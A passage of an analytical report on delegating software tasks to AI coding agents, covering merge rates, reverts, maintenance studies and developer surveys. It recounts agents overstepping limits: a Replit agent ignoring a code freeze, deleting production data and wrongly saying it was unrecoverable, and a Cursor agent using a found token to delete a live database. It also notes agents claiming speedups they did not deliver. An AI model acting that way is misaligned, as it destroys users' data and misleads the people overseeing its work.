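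A model can average 82% across a set of tasks without fully completing any of them. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. The important question for delegation is how long a person needs to supply what is missing. Changing a font takes a minute, but Hong found deeper faults in the research tasks, where models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any arrangement in which one agent approves another's output.

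According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff described a similar division of labor. They credited people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some researchers had worked out ideas for the newer model with Codex. They still considered themselves better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging quality, though one doubted this advantage would last long.

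METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before also concerns well-defined tasks. Infobae reports that METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR warns the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers easily verified tasks. The index may also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions are still a small part of the work.

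A "well-defined" task excludes much of what separates a mandate from a ticket: finding the problem, deciding whether it is worth solving and recognizing when the request is mistaken. If only checkable work is speeding up, progress raises the value of a well-written ticket more than that of a mandate. Mandates would still benefit somewhat, because they also involve writing code and running experiments, which the agent would do better.

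### Merge rates across repositories

The records of public projects cover far more tasks than any of these tests, but they are older and harder to interpret. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 closed pull requests that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Reviewers merged 69.3% of them. The rate was 84.0% for chores (routine maintenance), 82.1% for documentation, 71.2% for restructuring code, 66.1% for new features, 66.0% for bug fixes, 61.5% for tests and 55.4% for performance improvements.

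The ranking resembles the one in the .NET repository, where cleanup also did best and performance work worst. Pinna and colleagues suggest that agents do better on well-structured tasks, but add that reviewers may simply be less strict about documentation. Results also varied by agent, most of all for bug fixes, where reviewers merged 83.0% of Codex's pull requests and 45.6% of those by Devin, an agent from Cognition.

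Farrag cites an analysis that found larger changes were less likely to be merged, for every agent it covered. The .NET figures, where success recovered for the largest changes, show that careful scoping can offset this. Change size is also an imperfect measure of task length, since an agent can spend hours on a one-line repair.

Performance work is the clearest case, because running the code shows whether it got faster. For *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. Of the fixes no longer open, maintainers merged 57%. In five of the repositories, someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' fixes and 53% of the human ones.

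### Why a merge is not a success

Qi and colleagues then ran some of the fixes themselves. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 achieved the claimed improvement, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. Of 23 rejected fixes that ran, six achieved the claimed improvement.

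If these shares held for all the closed fixes, about 34 of every 100 would be merged and work, 23 would be merged but not work, and 11 would be rejected even though they worked. The merge rate would be 57% and the true success rate 45%. These numbers are rough because the samples are small and the two groups are not strictly comparable. Qi and colleagues selected the merged fixes for changing a test and the rejected ones for reporting a measurement.

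Reviewers often have little evidence that an agent's performance fix works. One agent claimed to have cut a calculation in the scheduling program Cal.com from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change 1.1 hours after the agent opened it, and nobody reported running the measurement again. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. Agents have done far worse on controlled benchmarks that measure the speedup than a 57% merge rate would suggest. Qi and colleagues cite one benchmark in which agents solved fewer than 5% of 102 optimization tasks. In another, on 81 performance bugs in .NET projects, an agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% when it had to benchmark its own fix.

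The project's history with agents best predicted whether a fix was merged. Maintainers merged 31–37% of performance fixes where the agent had a poor record or none in that repository, and 70% where it had a good one. The rate ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the project had merged other agent-written work. Some of this is sensible, because a good record is evidence about the next proposal. But merge rates also depend on how welcoming a project is. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections, so researchers can't tell whether those fixes were bad or unwanted.

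Merge rates also depend on which pull requests are counted. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used the same data source as Pinna and colleagues but kept 33,549 pull requests, leaving out only two rare types. Copilot's merge rate, averaged over task types, was 45%. Pinna and colleagues reported 68.0% because they excluded pull requests that were still open or had drawn no response from anyone except the author. Rahman and colleagues also found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests, and on 98.2% of Codex's. The data don't show whether developers checked the merged changes without writing anything or merged them without much checking.

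Merge rates also don't measure how much work people do on a pull request before merging it. In the .NET repository, people added their own commits to half of the agent's merged pull requests. An agent whose work always needs an hour of repair could have a perfect merge rate and still take more time than it saves.

### Varying length and detail together

An experiment could measure the effects of length and vagueness together without asking developers to write any code. Researchers would collect finished tickets with recorded work times ranging from half an hour to several days. They would prepare three versions of each request: the full ticket, only the complaint that led to it, and the complaint plus a simulated colleague who knows the full ticket and answers questions. Agents would attempt all three versions in a copy of the project from before the fix.

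Maintainers who don't know which version the agent received would say whether they'd accept its work without changes, because a different but equally good answer to the complaint might fail the original tests. If agents succeeded on 60% of full tickets and 40% of complaints, around 100 tickets would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether vagueness reduces success more on longer tasks would take roughly 400 tickets. At 25 minutes per review, 1,200 results would need 500 hours of maintainers' time, or $75,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial.

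If vagueness lowers success rates by about the same amount at every task length, growing time horizons should eventually make mandates reliable enough to compete with tickets. If the reduction grows with length, an agent could have a time horizon of months on well-defined work and still fail at most mandates. And if answering a few of the agent's questions restores most of the lost success, companies could start with a loose goal and let the agent ask for the missing details, provided someone is available to answer.

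## Later costs: maintenance, reverts and accidents

After a change is merged, somebody may still have to undo it, fix a bug it caused, or work around it for years because it is hard to follow. In the earlier example, a few extra defects per hundred tickets could cancel the time saved by delegating if each took long enough to deal with. Delegating may therefore postpone work rather than save it, and a broad mandate may leave more work for later. Agents with access to live systems can also do damage that no code review would catch, because it happens while they work.

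### Reverts and bugs after merging

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged code for 90 days. The study covers 37,623 pull requests in popular public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them and people opened 4,027. For each merged pull request, Kraishan checked later commits to the file it had changed most, and counted the pull request as reverted if any of those commit messages indicated a revert.

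| Who opened it | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would explain. The agents' combined rate is 7.7%, but without Codex it is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate. Codex's lead is also uncertain. Kraishan drew the human pull requests from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but only 9,750 agent pull requests came from those repositories. At least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests in the table must therefore come from other projects, which may revert less for reasons unrelated to Codex.

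The measure is also crude. It counts a pull request as reverted if a team reverts somebody else's change to the same file, but doesn't count bad code that a developer rewrites without reverting. The overcounting may help explain why the human rate is more than ten times the 0.8% that Toub found in the .NET repository by counting reverts of particular pull requests.

Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to the file for every 100 lines the pull request changed. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but nearly all of that gap comes from dividing by the size of the pull request. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52, so if each file received three later commits, churn would be 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for people. Without that division, Kraishan rates the difference as negligible.

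Kraishan searched the added lines for signs of security weaknesses, such as a password written directly into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The rate was 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code, whose larger changes offer more places for a match. The differences per line were tiny, and a match doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

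Kraishan concludes that the extra maintenance work many people feared has not appeared within 90 days. He suggests that agents may write cautious, conventional code, or that people may give them bounded, well-specified tasks. The data don't show which explanation is right. If it is the second, the study supports delegating small tasks but provides little evidence about broad mandates.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, looked instead at bugs, comparing 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number by people from the same Python repositories and calendar quarter. To find which pull requests had caused bugs, they searched for later commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash", and traced the repaired lines back to the commit that had last changed them. They divided each project's time with agents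 into four equal periods. In all four, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the human ones had caused a bug, but the differences were negligible and only the last was statistically significant.

This kind of tracing makes many mistakes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a test in which only 39% of the commits their tool flagged had caused a bug, and the tool missed a third of those that had. Such errors can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of human changes and 15% of agent changes cause bugs. If the tool finds two-thirds of them and wrongly flags the same share of each group, it would report about 17% and 21%, so a bug rate that is 50% higher would look only 20% higher. But these errors would not normally make the worse group look better, so the study is reasonable evidence that these agents' changes were not much buggier than human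 ones.

The mix of tasks may also make the agents' results look better. Their most common jobs were documentation, tests and updates to outside packages, and a documentation change rarely breaks a program. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite two studies that found worse results. In one, which covered about 110,000 pull requests, less of the agents' code survived than of people's. In the other, agents' code contained more redundancy.

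### Warnings and complexity in Cursor projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured whole projects instead of single changes. The researchers found 806 public repositories with a Cursor settings file in their history and used the file's date as the adoption date. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched these repositories with 1,380 similar ones that never adopted Cursor and followed both groups for up to six months after adoption.

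In the first month, adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% on average, and code complexity rose by 42%. Both stayed high through the six months. Agarwal and colleagues later found a similar pattern after projects adopted agents.

Most of this increase came from having more code. After He and colleagues accounted for the size of the codebase, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%, so the code was somewhat harder to follow for its size.

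He and colleagues then found that projects with more warnings or more complex code added fewer lines the following month. They estimated that a 42% rise in complexity would lower the next month's output by about 22%. This supports the idea that time saved at first has to be made up later, but the slowdown cannot be the main reason the gain vanished. By their calculation, complexity would have to rise roughly threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel the initial gain.

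A simpler explanation is that some people stopped using Cursor. The researchers could see only that its settings file existed, not how much anyone used the tool. In the months when developers were still editing that file, the increases in output, warnings and complexity all continued. Those months may also have been busy for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that developers on some of the projects that lost their gain had lost interest in Cursor.

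### Extending code written with AI

The most direct way to measure maintenance is to have developers change code they didn't write. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They registered their plan in advance, which kept them from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without AI.

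The second group took about as long whether or not the code they inherited had been written with AI, and the quality of their work was similar. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the first phase, using AI had cut the median completion time by 30.7%, so the developers who used it seem to have saved time without making the second group's work slower or worse.

Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Participants had worked closely with an assistant on one feature, and each developer in the second phase extended it once. The experiment could also have missed a small slowdown. Suppose a feature takes 100 minutes by hand and 70 with AI, and each later change takes 100 minutes in hand-written code. If each change takes 10% longer in the AI-assisted code, three changes cancel the 30 minutes saved. AI would still save time overall on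 code that people seldom change, but not on a payment module that they change every month.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it measured | Period after the change | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reverts | 90 days | 6.1% to 14.5% by agent, against 11.5% for people |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Bugs traced to a change | About a year at most | Similar to people's, or slightly lower |
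| Borg and colleagues | Time for a new developer to extend the code | One task | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues | Checker warnings and complexity | Six months | Up 30% and 42% |

Warnings and complexity are signs that code may cause trouble, while a revert or a bug fix shows that someone found a problem and dealt with it. A function that is hard to follow can work correctly for years and cause extra work only when a customer needs it to do something new. Complexity can therefore rise over six months even if revert rates are ordinary over 90 days.

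The studies also use different units. He and colleagues count the warnings in a whole project, while Kraishan and Mazloomzadeh's team compare individual changes. If an agent's changes are as reliable as a person's but the project merges more of them, maintainers still have more bugs to fix. In Demirer and colleagues' figures, autocomplete and interactive agents together raised commits by about 145% and releases by 30%, which means roughly 1.9 times as many commits per release (2.45 ÷ 1.30). If every commit carries the same risk, each release carries nearly twice as many faults. This estimate is rough because agents may split work into smaller commits, but it shows how a team can have more maintenance to do even if the quality of each change doesn't drop.

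None of these studies recorded whether a developer had delegated a ticket or a mandate, so none can show whether broader delegation leads to more problems later. There are reasons to suspect it does. Cursor's agents built two versions of SQLite that passed the same tests, but one had more than six times as much code. A ticket's author would probably notice a change six times larger than expected. Someone who delegates a whole database has no expected size to compare it with. Balepur and colleagues' exam also showed that people understand code less well when an agent writes it, and a mandate leaves them with more unfamiliar code. However, an agent with a mandate can be told to spend part of its time cleaning up, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did, and few people write tickets for that.

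### Three accidents on live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people running online software businesses, was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, and an instruction file required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. After a query came back empty, the agent ran a database command anyway and deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

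The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration with real data, and he lost about 100 hours of work. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". Language models produce such explanations on request, so they are weak evidence of what caused the command.

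At the time, Replit used one database for testing and for the live app, so the agent needed no special permission to reach real data. Two separate databases would have prevented the loss, and Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive promised them within days. The agent now reads live data through a read-only copy and can't modify the original, according to Replit's documentation. But when the user publishes an update, changes that the agent made to the structure of the test database also apply to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so a user who approves them without checking carefully could still lose data.

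The second accident began with a much narrower job. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent hit a problem with login credentials in the staging environment, a copy used for testing. It found an access token on the developer's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes customers arriving to collect cars for which the rental firms could find no booking.

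Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or one environment. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent, and so would a delay. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request from a program deleted it at once. Railway recovered the data from its own off-site backups. It then extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs (Railway, 2026).

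The facts of the third accident are disputed. In December 2025 engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's own agent, Kiro, make some changes to a live system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, citing the Financial Times, says that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the interruption affected one cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions, and blamed incorrectly set permissions. Kiro normally asks before acting, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems. According to The Decoder, Amazon employees also described a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon denies that it happened.

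Accidents like these have continued with newer models. In July 2026 a developer's Claude Opus 5 agent mistook a live database for the test one, and backups restored only part of the lost data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* on the Russian site SecurityLab.

### Would a person have done the same?

Amazon argues that the December outage could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This is a reasonable argument, since an employee with the wrong permissions can delete a live system, and companies had good reasons to separate test data from real data long before agents existed. In a later dispute over outages in its online shop, Amazon said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, and that it was caused by a user's error which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far.

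Abdelwahab disagrees that agents are just another user. A person typing a command knows why they are typing it, but an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that interpretation can drift. People usually treat "production" as a warning even when the software gives no warning. They also tend to stop and ask for help when they realize they have made a mistake, while an agent may carry on and make things worse. Railway had a motive to stress the agent's part in the accident, because its own instant deletion also contributed. But a person with a broken staging login would be unlikely to look for another token and delete a storage volume to fix it.

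Agents can cause accidents more often than people even if they are no more careless, because they work faster. Suppose one command in 100,000 is destructive, whoever issues it. A developer who runs 50 commands a day would expect to issue one in about eight years of work. If she has ten agents each running 500 commands a day, she would expect one in 20 days. Safeguards that were good enough for rare human mistakes may not be at that rate.

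These accidents give little support to the idea that narrow tasks are safe and broad ones dangerous. The PocketOS agent was working on a test environment, and Replit's agent was not supposed to change anything during the freeze. Both agents did something nobody had asked for, and their access let them do real harm. Lemkin's emphatic written instructions did not protect him. Separate databases, limited tokens and delayed deletion would protect a company equally well whether the agent had a small ticket or a broad mandate.

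Access limits are harder to set for a mandate, though. A developer knows what an agent needs to fix the password form, but nobody can list in advance everything it might need to reduce the number of lost accounts. A read-only copy of the live data would cover much of that but would put customers' privacy at some risk. If the agent also has to try out fixes on real accounts, the company must either let it change them or have a person run each trial. Tight limits therefore hinder work on tickets very little, but they may remove part of what makes a mandate worth using.

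### How to measure the later costs

Borg and colleagues' second phase would work well as a test of delegation. Researchers could randomly assign new developers to extend features that agents had built from either tickets or mandates. If completion times varied as much as in METR's first trial, about 250 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference. At two hours per task and METR's original rate of $150 an hour, that would cost $75,000. The developers should be allowed to use AI this time, since almost everyone who maintains such code will. If they take no longer to extend the features built from mandates, there will be much less reason to worry about maintenance.

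Following existing projects for longer would take even less work. Kraishan released the code for the study, so anyone could check the same pull requests after two years instead of 90 days. That would show whether the complexity that He and colleagues measured eventually leads to bugs and reverts.

News reports can't show how often agents cause accidents, because nobody counts the agents that deleted nothing important. Cloud providers could measure a rate. Railway now delays deletions for 48 hours, so each canceled deletion is a record of a likely mistake that did no lasting harm. If agents used labeled tokens, Railway could compare how often customers cancel deletions by agents and by people. Detecting a difference between one canceled deletion in 1,000 and two in 1,000 would take about 23,500 deletions in each group. Customers could also label each agent's job as a ticket or a mandate, which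 would show whether broad goals lead to more of these mistakes among agents with the same access.

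## How developers delegate in practice, and what they say it gains

Few of the studies so far recorded what people asked agents to do, but the companies that sell coding agents can see the requests. Their logs show who made which decisions during a session, but not whether anyone used the result. The main sources on what developers think they gain are surveys and first-person accounts.

### Who decides what in a session

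Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude made each one; no researcher read the transcripts. The model separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

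On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning decisions are roughly the ones specified in a good ticket, so the typical session was closer to scoped delegation than to a broad mandate, though the agent still made about 30% of the planning decisions as it worked.

Anthropic also counted actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four prompts. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, twice as many as when the user made most of the execution decisions. But 16 actions is still a small job, and finding the password-reset form, correcting it and running the tests could easily take that many. Most sessions in which Claude did the planning probably consisted of short, vague requests rather than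 attempts to hand over a week's work. Only about 2% of all sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

The study excludes unattended runs, in which a person or a program starts Claude Code with one prompt and no conversation follows. Anthropic concedes that these runs are a substantial share of activity. Some repeat fixed instructions and others pursue a broad goal, so including them could raise or lower the 70% figure. But many of the real mandates are probably among the excluded runs.

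### What experts do differently

The same model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating doesn't depend on job title, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust is a novice, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce is an expert. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and an expert's to 12.

Much of that gap comes from experts doing different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to a difference of about 41% (1.09⁴ = 1.41), compared with 140% in the raw figures.

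Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had succeeded and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. In sessions of the same kind and value, novices reached this standard 15% of the time and users at intermediate level or above 28–33% of the time. These figures are not comparable with a merge rate, because many useful sessions leave no such evidence. The rates of at least partial success were 77% for novices and 91–92% for everyone else. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's.

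Part of the link between expertise and success may come from the definitions. The model judged expertise by how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A user who asks for tests is more likely to finish with passing tests, which count as evidence of success. This overlap is still useful for choosing between tickets and mandates, because a good ticket consists mostly of precise directions and a stated check. Sessions with those features succeeded about twice as often as sessions without them. But nobody assigned the features at random, so the people who write such requests may simply be better at everything else too.

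Knowing how to code mattered less, with people in software jobs reaching verified success in 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in 26%. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. People were handing over more kinds of work, which is different from handing over broader goals.

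### How long agents run, and who is watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how long Claude worked after each prompt before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably explain only part of it.

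Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate is not comparable with the time agents spend working, because 42 minutes of an agent's work may cover several hours of a person's. Users may also be right to hold back. Even in October 2026, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. Anthropic earns more when agents run longer, which is another reason for caution about its conclusion.

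Approval habits changed more clearly with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people around their tenth session. If a session has four turns and interruptions are independent, experienced users would interrupt at least once in 31% of sessions and new users in 19%.

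Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user chose otherwise, so the rising share reflected users' choices. Auto mode is now the usual starting mode, so the same measurement would be a much worse indicator of trust.

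The reasons for stopping are more relevant to scope. When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Developers therefore give the agent much of the ticket after work has begun, which may be an efficient way to delegate. In the earlier example, answering five questions took the developer about as long in total as writing the full ticket.

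### How much of the code agents write

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 how they had produced the previous month's code. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that agents wrote about 47% of it entirely, while people wrote 38% with some help from AI and 27% by hand. The shares are approximate and add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.

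Developers' habits varied widely around these averages. About 31% mostly used agents, which wrote 84% of their code, while another 23% still wrote about three-quarters of theirs by hand. About a quarter of senior developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors. Agents wrote that much for 32–35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea, and for around 16% in Europe.

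Agent use looks lighter in public projects. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) counted 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 popular repositories. A few projects accounted for most of them, and the median repository had only one or two in three months. These counts can be consistent with heavier use, since a developer who works with an interactive agent usually submits the code under her own name.

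Some companies delegate much more. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that agents now produce more than 70% of the change requests at Uber, where engineers still have to approve some of the steps. Agents' share of the code may differ, because a one-line fix and a large rewrite each count as one request.

### What developers are willing to hand over

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its 2026 survey. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* asked how far people trust AI's output at work, and 14,304 answered that question:

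| How far respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow calls this a huge increase in trust, from 31% a year earlier to 87%. But the 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk work or only after checking it, answers that many cautious people would choose. The respondents are also volunteers, not a random sample, as Our World in Data warns.

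Developers' use of AI largely matches these answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well, 61% to debug, and only 20% to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

The willingness to delegate whole tasks is rising quickly. JetBrains asked developers in 2025 and again in 2026 which jobs they would leave to AI, and ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」* (2026) gives the results:

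| Job | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Restructuring existing code | 38% | 60% |
| Writing application logic | 18% | 50% |
| Reviewing code | 33% | 43% |

Most developers (54%) were still not ready to leave debugging to an agent, although many already use AI to help with it.

Neither company asked whether people prefer to delegate small tasks or broad goals, but the answers about trust are relevant. The 48% who trust what they can easily verify might be comfortable delegating a ticket that comes with a test. Progress on a broad goal, such as reducing the number of lost accounts, can't be checked quickly, and the agent has to make important decisions along the way. Only 6.6% of respondents would trust it with those decisions.

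Developers may come to trust AI with more work as they use it. In GitHub's *The new identity of a developer*, advanced users say they gradually became willing to delegate more, moving from completions to chat, then to AI-based editors, and finally to several agents at once. GitHub interviewed people who had reached the last stage, so the interviews can't show how many developers stop earlier because the next step didn't help them.

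### What developers say they gain

Developers often report gains from AI. In JetBrains' yearly survey of 28,945 developers, 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster and 73% said they were more productive overall, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). But 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. They seem to have saved time on writing and lost some of it to checking, as the third view implies.

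Software vendors' surveys tend to report more positive results. In a survey of more than 550 engineers and engineering leaders by Temporal (2026), which sells infrastructure for running agents, 91.1% thought agents had improved or "revolutionized" their productivity, though 41.1% had problems with agents at least daily.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. It tried to separate speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, from value, meaning how much more useful the work was to the respondent, the team or its leaders. To measure value, it asked, among other things, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to hire as a replacement.

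In METR's survey, the median estimate was a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on how the question was worded. METR used one of these wordings to ask about other years too. The median estimates of the gain in value were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x.

An example adapted from METR shows how a large gain in speed can bring only a small gain in value. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week having AI build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand, 30 times as long. AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without it, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so she can truthfully report that she worked 3.9 times as fast. If she would have given up at most six hours of ordinary research to have the website, the week was worth 42 hours of her ordinary work, a 5% gain in value.

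The gap is narrower when the extra work is as useful as the Bun rewrite, because much of the apparent gain is then real. Supporters of broad mandates therefore need evidence that the work is valuable. An agent that finds its own tasks will almost certainly complete many hours' worth of them, but it is unclear how many of those tasks anyone wanted.

### Why reported gains run high

The website also shows the most common source of exaggeration, which is counting hours saved on jobs that people would otherwise have skipped. This is why Deng called the savings in METR's transcripts an upper bound. Even on work that had to be done anyway, a person who feels three times as fast may assume the output is worth three times as much, although the tenth chart in a paper adds less than the first.

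Survey answers also depend on memory. METR's respondents had to recall in 2026 how much AI had helped them a year earlier, and their estimate was 1.3x. METR notes that this is close to what developers believed during its 2025 trial, when AI was slowing them down. The respondents and trial participants were different people, so AI may have helped the respondents even though it slowed the participants. But the similar estimates don't show that either group was right. JetBrains (2026) compared survey answers with two years of activity logs from 800 developers and concluded that AI had changed their working habits in ways they often failed to notice.

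METR looked closely at the answers of the seven people who reported a gain in value of 10x or more on at least two of its questions. Two had public work that METR could check, and it was confident that both were overstating the gain. Two others described abilities that METR doubted agents had. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in output than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. These were the most extreme answers, so they don't show that the median is equally inflated.

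METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR's tentative explanation is that they learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions. They may also have become too skeptical, or their work may suit AI less well. The rest of the sample came largely from GitHub, academic directories, social media and METR's contacts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply.

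Reported gains don't always grow over time. Atlassian, which makes the ticket tracker Jira, found that the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. By contrast, METR's respondents believed their gains had grown over roughly the same period.

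The two surveys may differ only because they asked different people different questions. But hours saved are hard to judge once a tool becomes routine. Someone who fills the freed time with more work may feel that she has saved nothing, and after two years with AI she may not remember how long things used to take. If that is what happened, the 26% is too low for the same reason that other reports are too high, which is that people are comparing their week with an imagined week without AI.

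### Two developers' accounts

Personal accounts differ as much as the surveys do. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) contrasts Marc Backes, a senior engineer at the software company Directus, with Simon Willison, who founded the open-source project Datasette. Backes used to enjoy building features and solving technical problems, but now spends more time asking agents to do it. He calls the work "definitely less fulfilling" and feels pressure to keep up, which comes from the industry and not his manager. Willison finds his job much more fulfilling because he can finish projects alone that would once have needed a small team.

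Willison is his own manager and picks his own projects, so whatever he delegates serves a goal he chose. If Backes is typical of employed developers, delegation may take away the part of the job they liked and leave them specifying and checking the work. The two men disagree about how satisfying it is to work this way, and neither argues about how large a delegated task should be.

Toub's tickets at Microsoft were far smaller jobs than Sumner's rewrite of Bun, but both developers made the design decisions themselves and delegated the execution, much like the average user in Anthropic's sessions.

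### What the reports show that trials miss

Even if inflated, the reports in METR's survey cover work that its trials had to leave out, including things people would never have started without AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had a model guess the salaries and partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit. Still, the answer suggests that people are not just being polite when they report that AI helps them.

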